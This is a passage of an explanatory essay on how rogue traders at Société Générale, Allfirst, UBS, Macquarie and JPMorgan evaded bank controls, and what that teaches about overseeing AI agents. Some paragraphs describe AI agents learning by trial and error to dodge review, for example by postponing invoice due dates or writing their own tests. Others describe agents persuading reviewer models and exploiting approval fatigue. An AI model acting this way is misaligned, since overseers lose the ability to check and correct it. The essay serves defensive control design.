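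All these date changes left traces. Between June 2020 and December 2021 Klein accounted for 9,269 of the 13,311 cancelled, amended and backdated entries on his desk, or 70%. He averaged more than 20 every working day, though this count includes his honest trades. His supervisors received a weekly report on such entries that ran to thousands of lines, so they relied on the summary at the top. Until May 2021 the summary left out futures cleared through an exchange. The bank then added them to the underlying data but had the system mark them as explained, on the grounds that the evening comparison already covered them. The FCA points out that the comparison did not cover entries with future dates.

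A check on Klein's profits had a similar weakness. Staff compared a trader's own estimate of the day's profit with the bank's figure, but they had to investigate backdated trades only if the trades changed the profit by more than $50,000. Klein had asked them what the threshold was. It applied to the net amount, so he could enter large false gains and losses that nearly cancelled out. On one day in November 2021, the backdated amounts exceeded $50 million, and the staff accepted his explanation that he had entered a wrong date.

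The scheme ended on 23 February 2022, when Klein closed one of his fictitious trades and reopened it the same day, which caused a limit breach in a routine risk report. He confessed the next day. Macquarie (2024) stresses that the bank itself detected and reported the trading. The FCA credited the bank for cooperating but noted that reviews had identified weaknesses in these controls before Klein entered his first false trade.

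An AI agent could learn a change of method like Klein's by trial and error. A payments agent that can edit due dates might find that managers question invoices due this week and ignore those due next month. If its score falls whenever a manager asks a question, training will favour the later dates. An agent that cannot change an invoice after submitting it could still submit it with a late due date, but could not keep postponing that date.

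### Fixed and random checks

Suppose a bank checks its records only on the last day of the month. A requester who knows this can make a false entry on the 5th and remove it five working days later, on the 12th, and the check cannot detect it, however thorough it is.

Now suppose that each day the bank decides at random, with no warning, whether to check, and the chance of a check is 10%. The chance that the entry escapes for all five days is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of catching it is 41%. In general, if the bank checks each day with probability *p* and the entry lasts *d* days, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*.

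This comparison slightly favors the random check, because a probability of 0.1 a day means about two checks a month instead of one. With one check a month on average, or a probability of 1 in 21 each working day, the chance of catching the entry falls to 22%. An honest mistake that lasted five days would still be in the records at the end of the month about 5 times in 21, or 24% of the time. A fixed check is therefore slightly better than a random one at finding accidents, which may be why banks are content with it, but it is useless against someone who plans around it.

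Société Générale's month-end check caught none of Kerviel's nine false valuation adjustments. According to the dates in the bank's report, at least one of them was in the records on 27 working evenings. If the bank had also run random checks, with a 10% chance of a check each working evening, it would have had a 94% chance of checking on at least one of those 27 evenings.

Short-lived entries offer little protection against random checks if the requester has to keep replacing them. A trader hiding a real position of €30 billion needs a false trade beside it every day he holds it. Replacing one false trade with another therefore doesn't reduce the number of days on which he could be checked. Over 45 working days, roughly the length of Kerviel's second large bet of 2007, the chance of at least one check is 99%.

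Random checks are less reassuring when losses build up quickly. Kerviel built the €49 billion position in 13 working days, between 2 and 18 January 2008. The same random check would have had a 75% chance of falling within that period, and it might have come only near the end.

All these figures assume that the checker recognises a false entry. If that happens only half the time, independently at each check, the 41% falls to 23%. Even half may be too high, because the Société Générale staff who noticed Kerviel's entries often accepted his explanations. The checks must also come as a surprise. If a trader gets an hour's warning, or can cancel a trade as soon as someone asks about it, checking at random times no longer helps. The checker should therefore copy the records before asking questions.

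### Keeping a record of what has gone

A bank can avoid much of the timing problem by checking the history of its records as well as their current state. If the system keeps every entry and every later change, a check on the last day of the month can include a false trade that the requester entered on the 5th and cancelled on the 12th, even if they knew the date of the check. Société Générale reported that it had no controls on cancelled or modified trades, or on trades with a deferred start date. The inspectors thought such controls would probably have exposed the fraud.

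Honest traders also cancel and amend trades, which makes fraudulent changes hard to pick out. After the fraud, the inspectors searched the bank's trading businesses around the world for methods and warning signs like Kerviel's. They found 315 people whose activity needed a closer look, and none turned out to be using his methods. The search was reasonable after a loss of €4.9 billion, but few banks would want to repeat it every month.

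The report therefore has to be short enough to read. At Macquarie, a table with one row per trader would have shown Klein's 70% share, which nobody noticed among thousands of lines. The report should also go to the trader's current supervisor, who should have to respond to it, which did not happen at UBS.

Société Générale's inspectors used another method that a bank could apply routinely. They recalculated the risk of Kerviel's portfolios for past dates, using records from which the false trades had since been deleted, and compared the results with the bank's original calculations. In the netting example above, the original figure would be €50 million and the new one €49 billion. This method catches false hedges that are later deleted. It would not have caught Klein's while he kept moving their dates, because they were still in the records. To catch those, a bank needs to count amendments.

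Early confirmation shortens the time a false entry can go unchecked. FINMA wants banks to seek confirmation of every trade, including internal ones, and to refer unconfirmed trades to more senior staff. If a trade starts in 30 days, confirming it on the first day instead of the 25th removes almost all the time that Kerviel relied on. The counterparty has to be willing to answer that early, which was not the custom in 2008.

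A stricter rule would count trades that add risk toward the reported position immediately, but count trades that reduce risk only after the other side has confirmed them. Under that rule, Kerviel's fictitious sales would have hidden nothing, and reports would have shown the desk over its limit in 2005 or 2006, before the position reached €49 billion in 2008. Honest traders would sometimes appear to be over their limits while they waited for confirmation. If confirmations arrive within a couple of hours, as the Foreign Exchange Committee recommends for currency trades, this would probably be a tolerable nuisance.

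FINMA also suggests that banks create fictitious entries to test their controls. If a bank plants 20 false trades over a year and the staff question 10 of them, it has a rough estimate that its checks recognise about half of false entries. The bank can use that estimate in the calculation above instead of a guess, if the staff do not know which trades are tests.

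## Controlling the figures the reviewer uses

John Rusnak kept false trades on Allfirst's books for weeks at a time without having to cancel them before each check, because several of the checks used figures he supplied. The back office accepted his argument that certain trades needed no confirmation. The exchange rates used to value his positions passed through his computer, as did part of the data used to calculate his value at risk. Even a careful reviewer would have reached the wrong answer from those figures.

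Allfirst hired Rusnak in 1993 to trade currencies with the bank's own money. He told his managers that he profited from small price differences between options and forwards, which are agreements to exchange currencies at a fixed rate on a later date. This should be fairly safe, because a forward offsets each option. But most of his real positions were plain bets with forwards. He bought a lot of yen for future delivery, the yen fell, and by about 1997 he had large losses to hide.

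### How two fictitious options made an asset

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike price, until the option expires. The buyer pays the seller a premium for this right. If the strike price is far above the market price, the option is "deep in the money", and the premium is large because the owner could immediately sell for much more than the market price.

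Suppose 10 billion yen is worth $80 million on the market. An option to sell 10 billion yen for $100 million is then worth about $20 million. Rusnak would enter two fake trades at the same moment, supposedly with the same bank in Tokyo or Singapore. In one, Allfirst sold such an option for $20 million, and it expired that day. In the other, Allfirst bought an option with the same strike price for $20 million, and it expired about a month later.

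| | Net cash | Option sold | Option bought | Effect on the books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When he enters the pair | 0 | −$20 million | +$20 million | 0 |
| After the first option expires | 0 | 0 | +$20 million | +$20 million |

The two premiums cancelled, so no money had to move. When the first option expired, its liability disappeared from the books, as if the bank in Tokyo had chosen not to use the option. The second option stayed on the books as a $20 million asset and hid a real loss of the same size. A yen put gains value when the yen falls, so this option also looked like a hedge for Rusnak's bets on the yen. As each option came due, he replaced it with new false ones.

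Anyone who understood options could have spotted two faults in the pair. A real bank in Tokyo would have exercised its option rather than lose $20 million, and an option with a month to run should not cost exactly the same as one that expires within hours. But Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz found that Allfirst produced no report listing the one-day options as they expired, and that its system did not alert supervisors when a valuable option expired unused. Once the suspicious one-day option had expired, the remaining one looked like an ordinary asset.

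The investigators recommended flagging every option that expires unexercised while in the money. Banks customarily exercise in-the-money options automatically, so few would have been flagged, and nearly all of those would have been worth asking about.

### The trades that nobody confirmed

Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade. At first Rusnak forged broker confirmations to support his false options, but he mostly stopped in September 1998. By then he had apparently persuaded the employee who handled confirmations not to confirm the paired options, arguing that no net cash changed hands. This may also have suited the employee, who would otherwise have had to call Asia in the middle of the night.

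The employee told the investigators that the decision not to confirm offsetting pairs with Asian counterparties was made at a meeting in early 2000 that more senior treasury staff attended. The investigators could not get anyone else to corroborate this, and the practice had begun well before 2000.

The exemption depended entirely on details Rusnak typed in, whoever approved it. He chose the counterparty and both premiums, so he could make any false trade qualify. The argument for the exemption was also wrong, because equal premiums only mean the two trades cancel in cash on the first day. What the bank is owed afterwards depends on when each option expires.

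When the back office finally telephoned the counterparties in early 2002, those it reached either had no such options on their books or did not trade them. A later review of 71 counterparties found that every recorded trade with 19 in Asia was false. A call to any of those 19 would have exposed him.

### Exchange rates that passed through the trader's computer

A trader who can change the exchange rates used to value open positions can change the reported profit without changing any trades, so Allfirst's written policy required prices from sources independent of the traders.

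The bank struggled to follow this policy. A federal regulator raised the problem in 1995. In 1998 Allfirst's internal auditors found that the treasury department was still not getting its monthly rates independently. Managers replied that the department was now doing so, and an audit two years later confirmed this. But in July 2000 an analyst in the bank's risk-assessment group discovered that the daily rates came through Rusnak.

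The lapse began as an attempt to save work. Staff had been printing rates from Reuters, a market-data company, and checking them by hand. In 2000 an employee in risk control proposed a spreadsheet that would load the rates directly. Rusnak insisted that he needed the rates too, to monitor his own value at risk, and suggested a feed from one of his files. The employee then built a system that sent the rates from Rusnak's Reuters terminal to his hard disk, and from there to a database that the front, middle and back offices all used. According to this employee, Allfirst would not pay $10,000 for a separate Reuters feed to the back office.

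Rusnak had a plausible reason to see the rates, but everyone else's copy did not need to pass through his computer. Read-only access to a database that someone else maintained would have been enough.

The risk-assessment analyst wrote in her notes that "technically, the trader/s could manipulate the rates", but apparently did not alert senior managers. In 2001 she and her successor asked Rusnak for the spreadsheet. They saw immediately that the cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies he traded most, were taking values from outside Reuters. The bank moved to a safer method that October, 14 months after she first raised the concern.

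Nobody then checked whether Rusnak had used the opportunity. The internal auditors were reassured that his rates matched the market at the time of the repair. Specialists from Allied Irish Banks (AIB), Allfirst's parent company in Dublin, later established that he had manipulated prices. He seems to have stopped in April 2001, around the time the analysts obtained the spreadsheet. The auditors' comparison could not have revealed the earlier manipulation, because it tested only current rates.

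Rusnak mostly falsified the forward points, the adjustments that turn today's exchange rate into a rate for later delivery. This kept his reported losses within his monthly stop-loss limit of $200,000, the amount he was allowed to lose before he had to stop trading.

The managers' reply in 1998 and the audit in 2000 may both have been accurate, because they concerned the monthly rates and the analyst's discovery concerned the daily ones. To check whether a fix has lasted, an auditor has to trace each figure back to its source again, including any figure that staff have since started to collect in a new way.

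### Trades that existed only in a spreadsheet

When the false options did not lower Rusnak's value at risk enough, he also used "holdover" trades, which were supposedly made after the day's cut-off time and had to be included in the risk calculation. An employee was meant to check his value at risk independently, but used a spreadsheet that collected the holdovers from Rusnak's personal computer.

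He supplied holdovers that appeared to shrink his open position but never entered them in the trading system, so the back office had nothing to confirm. AIB's finance staff sampled 58 days over three months and found holdovers on 52 of them. He sometimes left the same one in place for three days in a row.

A genuine holdover should appear among the next day's trades, so comparing the reported holdovers with those trades would have exposed the false ones. Nobody at Allfirst did this, although the internal auditors and the risk-control staff both knew that the trader often reported holdovers.

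*Yet Another Scandal*, a teaching case by Nahata and Stauber from New York University's business school, includes a diagram that traces the exchange rates, the holdovers and the false options into the value-at-risk figure. Rusnak had corrupted all three, so the middle office could have repeated the calculation many times and got the same wrong result.

The general ledger was harder for him to control from day to day. It showed his profits and losses swinging widely during the month and settling by the end. Nobody compared it with the daily profit reports. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz thought a proper comparison would certainly have raised questions, because it would have shown that he often exceeded his stop-loss limit.

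### Real cash and hidden debts

Rusnak used false assets to hide his losses, but Allfirst still had to pay real money when his forwards settled. By 2001 the finance department and the auditors had asked about his growing use of the bank's funds, and his supervisor told him to reduce it.

From February 2001, Rusnak raised the money elsewhere by selling five genuine options, all deep in the money, for a total of $300 million. These were in effect loans, because Allfirst received cash at once and would probably owe a large sum when the options expired a year later. Allfirst's books recorded the debts at first, but Rusnak removed them by entering false trades that appeared to buy the options back.

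| End of year | Hidden loss | Rusnak's bonus for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $89.8 million | $122,441 |
| 2000 | $300.8 million | $78,000 |
| 2001 | $674.0 million | $220,456 (never paid) |

The 2001 figure consisted of $293.2 million in false assets and $380.8 million in unrecorded debts. An auditor who tested only whether the bank's assets existed would have missed more than half of the total.

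Rusnak's bonus formula for 2001 gave him 30% of any profit above five times his salary, or $560,000. If the bank followed this formula exactly to reach his bonus of $220,456, it credited him with a profit of about $1.3 million. His hidden loss grew by $373 million that year.

A grand jury indicted Rusnak in 2002, and he later pleaded guilty to bank fraud. The Herald-Standard reported that his lawyers said he had not personally profited from the deception, while AIB pointed to his bonuses. He received $328,543 in bonuses for 1998 to 2000, which is a lot compared with his salary of just over $100,000 but tiny compared with the losses. He may have cared more about keeping his job.

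### Real trades at flattering prices

At JPMorgan Chase in 2012, traders made their losses look smaller without inventing any trades. The bank's Chief Investment Office in London had built up an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed Bruno Iksil, who worked there, the London Whale. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put the loss at $6.2 billion or more.

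These contracts had no single market price. Dealers quoted one price for buying and a higher one for selling. Until January 2012, the London traders valued their contracts at or near the midpoint between the two. As their losses grew, they began to pick prices towards the end of the range that favoured them. On a position of $100 billion, a price a tenth of a percent better adds $100 million to its reported value.

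For several days in March, one trader kept a spreadsheet comparing the office's prices with midpoint prices. By 16 March the office had reported losses of $161 million for the year. Using midpoint prices would have added another $432 million to those losses.

Accounting rules allowed the traders to use whichever price in the range best represented what a contract was worth, so they could defend any single favourable price. The evidence against them was that the office had changed its practice just as it began to lose money, and that the changes consistently made the losses smaller. The valuation control group whose job was to test the traders' prices let them through. In July the bank cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million because it no longer trusted that the traders had priced the contracts in good faith. Prosecutors charged two of the traders in 2013 and dropped the case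 in 2017, so no criminal trial tested whether they had been dishonest.

Confirmation would have exposed Rusnak's options but could not have exposed these prices. The other banks would have agreed that every trade existed on the stated terms, but they disagreed about what the trades were worth. Parties to such contracts regularly exchange collateral (money or securities that protect each side if the other fails to pay), and the amount depends on the contracts' current value. The London office's collateral disputes with other banks reached $690 million. JPMorgan's investment bank was also valuing some identical contracts differently from the London office. In May a senior risk manager ordered the London office to use midpoints from an independent pricing service, as the investment bank did, which resolved the disputes in the other banks' favour.

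The office also changed the way it measured risk. In January 2012 it exceeded its value-at-risk limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank's own limit for four days. At the end of the month the bank approved a new model, which cut the office's figure from $132 million to $66 million. A member of the office's staff had designed the model, which ran on spreadsheets that required someone to paste in data by hand.

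JPMorgan's management task force reported in 2013 that one formula in the new model was wrong. It was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 9.5% of the average but only 4.8% of the sum, so the mistake halved the measured volatility. It is unclear how much of the fall in value at risk came from this mistake, which may have been an honest one. But people have little reason to look for mistakes in a calculation that has just brought them back under their limit. The bank returned to the old model in May 2012 and raised its figure for the office's average value at risk in the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

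### Two reviewers with one source

If a position's true value is *v* and the requester adds a distortion *d*, the bank's records show *v* + *d*. Every reviewer who reads those records will see the same figure, however large *d* is, and the bank might take their agreement as reassurance.

Suppose one reviewer gets an estimate from a source the requester cannot influence. This estimate has its own error *e*, so it equals *v* + *e* and differs from the distorted figure, *v* + *d*, by *d* − *e*. The reviewer can notice a distortion much larger than the error, but cannot tell one smaller than the error from ordinary disagreement between estimates.

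The yen is one of the most heavily traded currencies, so an independent yen rate has almost no error and would have exposed even a small distortion at Allfirst. JPMorgan's contracts had a range of defensible prices, and the traders could hide hundreds of millions of dollars in losses by choosing favorable prices within that range.

A second reader of the same source can catch the first reader's mistakes, such as an arithmetic slip or a missed line, but doesn't help if the source is false. The same limit applies when a company has a second AI model review an agent's work. If the manager and the second model both read only the agent's summary of an invoice, neither can notice what the summary left out, however different their judgement. A coding agent that writes the tests for its own program also supplies the evidence others use to judge its work.

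### Fetching the evidence directly

The remedy is for the reviewer to get evidence directly from a source the requester cannot alter. After the Allfirst fraud, Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz recommended that risk-control staff check every price used to value open positions with a market source, and that the bank's systems take prices straight from the market. They also wanted the back office to produce its own confirmation for every trade, even when no cash moves.

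How figures reach the reviewer matters as much as where they come from. Allfirst's fix in October 2001 used a computer disk that only the back office could access, but the back office still downloaded the rates at Rusnak's terminal. A $10,000 feed to another computer would have removed the need to use his terminal. Contact details also need protection, because a back office that calls a number supplied by the trader may reach the trader's friend. The investigators found that nobody at Allfirst validated counterparties' details and that traders had too much influence over how the bank recorded them.

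The reviewer also needs to ask counterparties what trades they have open with the bank. Their answers can reveal a debt that someone left out of the bank's records, which the reviewer would miss by asking only about recorded trades. The investigators recommended confirming all open trades with every counterparty once a year, on the same date for all of them. A single date makes it harder to move a position from one counterparty to another between checks.

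For a payments agent, the company could have its software fetch the original invoice from the mailbox where it arrived and show it to the manager beside the agent's request. The software would take the supplier's bank details from a file the agent can read but not edit. If the details on the invoice are new, an employee would call the supplier on a number already on file before the invoice arrived. The manager would then see a changed bank account whether or not the agent mentioned it.

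A manager who has to read every original document may save little time by using an agent. The company can automate the easy comparisons, such as matching amounts and account numbers, and have the manager review only the items that do not match. But someone other than the agent has to control the software that makes the comparisons.

### When there is no market price

Some positions have no outside price for the reviewer to check against. A contract written for one client may never trade again, so its value comes from a model whose inputs are partly guesses. The trader often knows more about those inputs than the reviewer does. Quotes from other dealers help, but those dealers may be guessing too, and a trader with a very large position can move the prices they quote.

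In these cases the bank can at least stop the requester from choosing the method after seeing the result. It can fix a rule in advance, such as always using the midpoint, and require someone outside the trading office to approve any change. The midpoint may be wrong for a particular contract, but the trader can't switch to a more flattering method when losses start. When the bank adopts a new risk model, it can keep running the old one for a few months and show the reviewer both figures. At JPMorgan, a reviewer who saw $67 million beside $129 million would have had reason to ask why they differed, though the comparison would not have shown which model was better.

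A counterparty's valuation is also informative, because its interests are usually opposed to the trader's. If a dozen counterparties all value a trader's contracts below what the trader claims, their incentives might explain some of the gap, but the bank should not let the trader's own office decide who is right. The bank could also test the valuation by selling a small part of the position, although the price may overstate what the whole would bring.

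Much of the work that companies give to AI agents is hard to check for the same reason. If an agent recommends launching a product and cites a customer survey, a reviewer can get the survey from the firm that ran it and compare the numbers. The reviewer will find it harder to establish whether the agent picked the most favourable of five reasonable forecasting methods, and can't test the forecast against sales figures until after the launch.

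## Reviewers who accept explanations they have not checked

Jérôme Kerviel's false trades raised many alerts. Société Générale's inspectors found 74, each an e-mail exchange about something in his trading that had looked wrong. Someone usually asked him for an explanation, and the query ended once he gave one.

Press reports at the time gave a higher count. Risk.net's *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* put it at 93. The table in Société Générale's February 2008 interim report adds up to 75, and the final report in May lists 74.

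The inspectors recorded why each type of control had failed to expose Kerviel, and the reasons are similar. In February 2007 the back office found a trade that did not match the broker's records, but dropped the matter after someone promised by e-mail that the trade would be cancelled. In May an employee noticed a trade that was due to mature on a Saturday. In December Kerviel himself asked why his brokerage fees were so high. The staff who looked into it were also surprised by the amount, but their job was only to check it against the invoices, so they did not tell their managers.

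The inspectors found just three cases in which control staff had failed to follow procedure. Following the rules more strictly would therefore have changed little. The rules required staff to obtain an explanation but did not require them to test it.

When his word was not enough, Kerviel forged e-mails from other firms, and Société Générale found seven of them. Four went to one employee, who had raised or helped to raise six of the alerts. Kerviel had forwarded all seven, one of them a month after the date on the message. The bank archived its staff's e-mail, and inspectors who searched the archive found none of the originals. A control employee could have asked for the same search or written to the supposed sender directly.

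### Eight trades in January 2008

At the end of 2007 Kerviel had eight false trades on the books that listed a subsidiary of the bank as the counterparty. In early January he changed the counterparty to a small outside broker. On 7 January the daily report on counterparty risk, meaning what the bank could lose if the other side failed to pay, showed a figure so large that staff suspected a mistake.

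An employee in a support team asked Kerviel about it the next day. He replied that the trades reflected "the give up of puts made late" and that he would rebook them. The employee later admitted to the inspectors that this explanation had made no sense to her. A colleague took over from her on 9 January and asked Kerviel twice to correct the problem. Kerviel cancelled the trades that evening, and by the next day they no longer appeared in the report. The colleague told the risk department that the problem was solved, without explaining exactly what it had been.

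The trades came up again on 15 January, when accountants used data from 8 January, before Kerviel had cancelled anything, to calculate how much capital the bank needed. One of them asked him about the trades and could not follow his answer either, but took the problem to a manager.

More than a dozen people then exchanged e-mails about it. One team reported receiving confirmations for the trades, but these were forgeries from Kerviel. A manager repeated Kerviel's false claim that the accounting department had approved how he recorded the trades. Kerviel's colleagues were now passing his statements to one another, and the statements looked more reliable than they had when they came from him.

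On 17 January he learned that the trouble arose because the broker had no collateral agreement, so he named a different bank as the counterparty. The next day he produced a forged e-mail from that bank. A manager who knew someone there suggested calling, and the call on Saturday 19 January showed that the trades were fictitious.

The reviewers could have called the broker just as easily on 8 January, the fifth of the 13 working days in which Kerviel built his €49 billion position.

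The derivatives exchange Eurex also questioned Kerviel's trading, writing to Société Générale twice in November 2007. One of its questions mentioned purchases of 6,000 DAX futures, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. To verify Kerviel's explanation, the compliance staff sent it to his manager, who did not react.

### Clearing breaks at UBS

Operations staff at UBS saw their role as helping the traders. The FSA describes a culture of clearing breaks based on whatever explanation the trader gave. The staff could flag an item for a supervisor in the bank's computer system, but they appear never to have done so.

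The supervisors also asked few questions. Kweku Adoboli's desk exceeded its risk limits four times in mid-2011. On one of those occasions, the desk's supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit and reminded them that they needed permission to exceed the limit. When staff reported Adoboli's late trades on 8 August, the supervisor spoke to him and told the staff that Adoboli would enter the trades that day, but did not ask why the trades were late.

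Later that month Adoboli explained another set of breaks by saying he had been too busy to enter fund trades and had entered futures instead. His managers told him in writing that this was unacceptable, but they did not find out whether his explanation was true.

He also needed help from product control, the finance team that checked the desk's profits. This team could set aside part of a reported profit or loss while someone corrected a booking error or waited for a late price. In August, Adoboli requested $1.6 billion of these adjustments, and a junior controller accepted them without challenging them adequately, although the desk's revenue for the whole second quarter had been $52 million.

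UBS's 2008 review had already found that control staff did not challenge traders enough, and the follow-up review in December 2010 concluded that communication and training had dealt with the problem. The junior controller accepted Adoboli's adjustments eight months later.

### Why staff gave way

Workload may only partly explain why reviewers accepted Kerviel's explanations without checking them. Trading volumes at Société Générale had doubled in a year, and the middle office was short of staff throughout 2007. One accountant handed over the query about the eight trades because he had too much else to do. But the staff did find time to send emails and attend meetings. If the bank had added people without changing its procedures, they might have collected more explanations from Kerviel and still not checked them.

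Staff also grew used to warnings. Junior operations staff at UBS expected Adoboli's desk to produce a lot of breaks, so another one did not seem worth reporting. Société Générale's market-risk team blamed its alerts about Kerviel on recurring problems with recording trades. Earlier false alarms are a good reason to worry less about a new one only if someone checked that they were false.

Traders' status made it harder for control staff to question them. Some of UBS's middle-office staff hoped to become traders, and the FSA thought this might have led them to side with the traders, though its investigation did not test this for particular people. At Allfirst, the back office skipped confirmations at John Rusnak's request, and investigators said he bullied staff who questioned him.

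Finally, few managers investigate unusually high profits. The UBS desk earned $9 million in 2010, and in the second quarter of 2011 it earned about 23 times its 2010 quarterly average. Its managers expected some increase, because the desk had moved to a new division and received higher limits, but they did not ask where the rest came from. Kerviel's declared earnings rose sixfold in 2007 and made up 59% of his desk's total.

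These causes operated together, so the inquiries cannot tell us how much each one mattered. Two other cases come closer to isolating one.

### A chief executive's wire transfers

Heartland Tri-State Bank served farmers from Elkhart, Kansas, a town of about 2,000 people. Between 30 May and 7 July 2023, its chief executive, Shan Hanes, had it wire $47.1 million in ten transfers to a cryptocurrency account in his own name. The bank had only $13.7 million in capital, and it failed three weeks later. *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, describes how the transfers got through.

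Nobody had to disguise the wire requests. They named a cryptocurrency platform as the recipient, which was odd for a farm lender, and ranged from $1.4 million to $10.3 million. In a sample month the year before, the bank had sent 16 wires, only one of them above $1 million.

Heartland limited each sender to $5 million a day, and three of the first seven transfers exceeded that limit. On 24 June, after those seven transfers, the board adopted a new policy that cut the limit to $3 million and required more than one employee to complete each transfer. The remaining three transfers all exceeded the new limit.

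The employees followed the rule that two people must handle a transfer. But those who approved the transfers, including the chief financial officer, worked for Hanes. Hanes had been at the bank and its predecessor for about 30 years, was one of the larger shareholders and was a leading figure in the town. The Federal Reserve OIG believes that this made employees reluctant to question him. Workload is unlikely to explain why they approved the ten transfers, which were spread over six weeks at a bank that normally sent about 16 a month. Hanes's authority was probably not the only cause, because staff may have known too little about cryptocurrency fraud to recognise it.

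The chief financial officer alerted the Federal Reserve on 21 July, two weeks after the last transfer. The review described the fraud as alleged, but a court had sentenced Hanes by the time of Cory Nootnagel's *Statement* (2024) for the inspector general's office.

Hanes appears to have been a victim as well. Swindlers apparently persuaded him that he was investing, then took the money. A requester who believes his own explanation can be very convincing, so judging whether Hanes was sincere would not have protected Heartland. An AI agent can end up in Hanes's position if it reads a web page or e-mail written to mislead it.

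### 711 warnings in one window

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the box for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. There was no fraud, and the trader had nothing to gain from the mistake.

According to the FCA, a window appeared at 08:56 with 711 warning messages, and the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, adds that 65 of the messages were hard blocks. The trader overrode the other 646 without having to read them.

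The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A second window then showed the total value of the remainder, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm it.

Further automatic controls stopped most of the rest, but Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. A European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order at 09:10, and the bank lost $48 million.

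Three teams might have raised the alarm first. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave, and its stand-in did not act on 284 alerts. A third team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent its first e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and when nobody replied, it waited four hours before following up.

The FCA understandably criticised the design of the first window, but the trader also accepted the second, which was short and showed the right number. Someone who has just dismissed 646 warnings may well dismiss the next one out of habit. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013, but the London desk had no such block. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million.

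### People approving the actions of AI agents

Users of coding agents, which write and run software, face a milder version of Citigroup's window many times a day, because most of these agents ask by default for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of such prompts. It warned of approval fatigue, in which people who approve prompts repeatedly stop paying attention to what they are approving.

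Some users turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. That could be better supervision than clicking through prompts, as long as the user can see the harmful steps and still undo them.

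Unlike usage figures of this kind, experiments can establish how many bad actions people let through, because the researchers know which actions are bad. In 2025 Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju asked 248 people to supervise an agent in simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent proposed a plan, and the participants could change it before the agent carried it out. Their involvement could improve the results, but plans that merely looked plausible easily misled them.

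That year, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people about their use of AI at work. Those who had more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output. This supports the same conclusion, but more weakly, because people are poor judges of how hard they think, and it may be sensible to check a reliable tool less.

An AI agent can produce a fluent explanation in seconds for every query it receives, whereas a bank trader caught out by a question needs time to invent an answer. Training may also make models better at persuading the people who evaluate them. If a company closes a query whenever it gets a reasonable reply, as Société Générale did, an agent will have little trouble getting its queries closed.

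Anthropic took the opposite approach in March 2026, when it assigned some of Claude Code's approval decisions to a second AI model. The second model receives the user's request and the action the agent is attempting, but Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the second model missed 17%.

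### What an approval rate can't tell you

Approving 93% of requests may be right if 93% of them are sound. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 70 of them bad, and three reviewers each approve 930.

| Reviewer | Good requests rejected | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects only the bad requests | 0 | 0 |
| Catches half of the bad requests | 35 | 35 |
| Rejects 70 requests at random | about 65 | about 65 |

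To tell these reviewers apart, the company could have an expert examine a random sample of the requests each one approved. In a sample of 200, the expert should find about 14 bad requests for the random reviewer and none for the careful one. Finding none in 200 would suggest that less than about 1.5% of that reviewer's approvals are bad. The expert has to work from the original evidence, not the agent's account of it.

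Reading times are easier to collect. Someone who approves a 40-line script in one second has not read it, but a long delay doesn't show that they did, since they may have stepped away. The company can also compare approval rates for different kinds of action. If users approve commands that delete files as readily as commands that list them, they may not be reading either kind. A well-behaved agent might produce the same pattern by proposing deletions only when they are safe, so the pattern is only a reason to look further.

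### Closing a query properly

The person who has to explain a trade should not be able to close the query about it, either by answering it or by removing the trade. Someone else should close it and record what happened and the evidence for that account. An employee who cannot write this record has not understood the answer and should pass the query to someone more senior, as the accountant at Société Générale did on 15 January.

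The evidence should come from a third party. For most of Kerviel's trades, that was the supposed counterparty or the bank's own subsidiary. At ten minutes a call, checking all 74 of his alerts would have taken about 12 hours, spread over 20 months. Honest traders set off alerts too, so checking alerts across the whole bank would have taken far longer, and staff might have had to start with the largest amounts.

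Citigroup lost $2.7 million in 2018 after its staff did not rank alerts by size. A client wanted to move a large holding of shares from another bank, which required a purchase and an equal sale at the same moment. The exchange rejected both orders as too big. Citigroup's staff dealt with rejections one after another. They sent part of the purchase again, but saw the alert about the sale only after the market had closed.

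Larger amounts should also need approval from more senior people. One bank regulator told the Federal Reserve OIG that Heartland should have set its approval levels by the size of the transfer and the rank of the person requesting it. Another said any exception to the limits should have gone to the board. The board would then have had to consider the first transfer above $5 million, and Hanes would have had to persuade people who did not work for him. But three of the nine directors were insiders, and the others might have trusted him too.

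A company can make its approval prompts more useful by showing fewer of them. It should block some actions entirely, such as a $444 billion order, and allow many harmless ones without approval. Anthropic reported in 2025 that permission prompts fell by 84% when its staff ran Claude Code inside a sandbox, which limits the files and websites an agent can reach. The remaining prompts should show the reviewer what is unusual about the request. Citigroup's second window could have compared the order with the desk's normal order size and made the trader type the total instead of clicking "OK".

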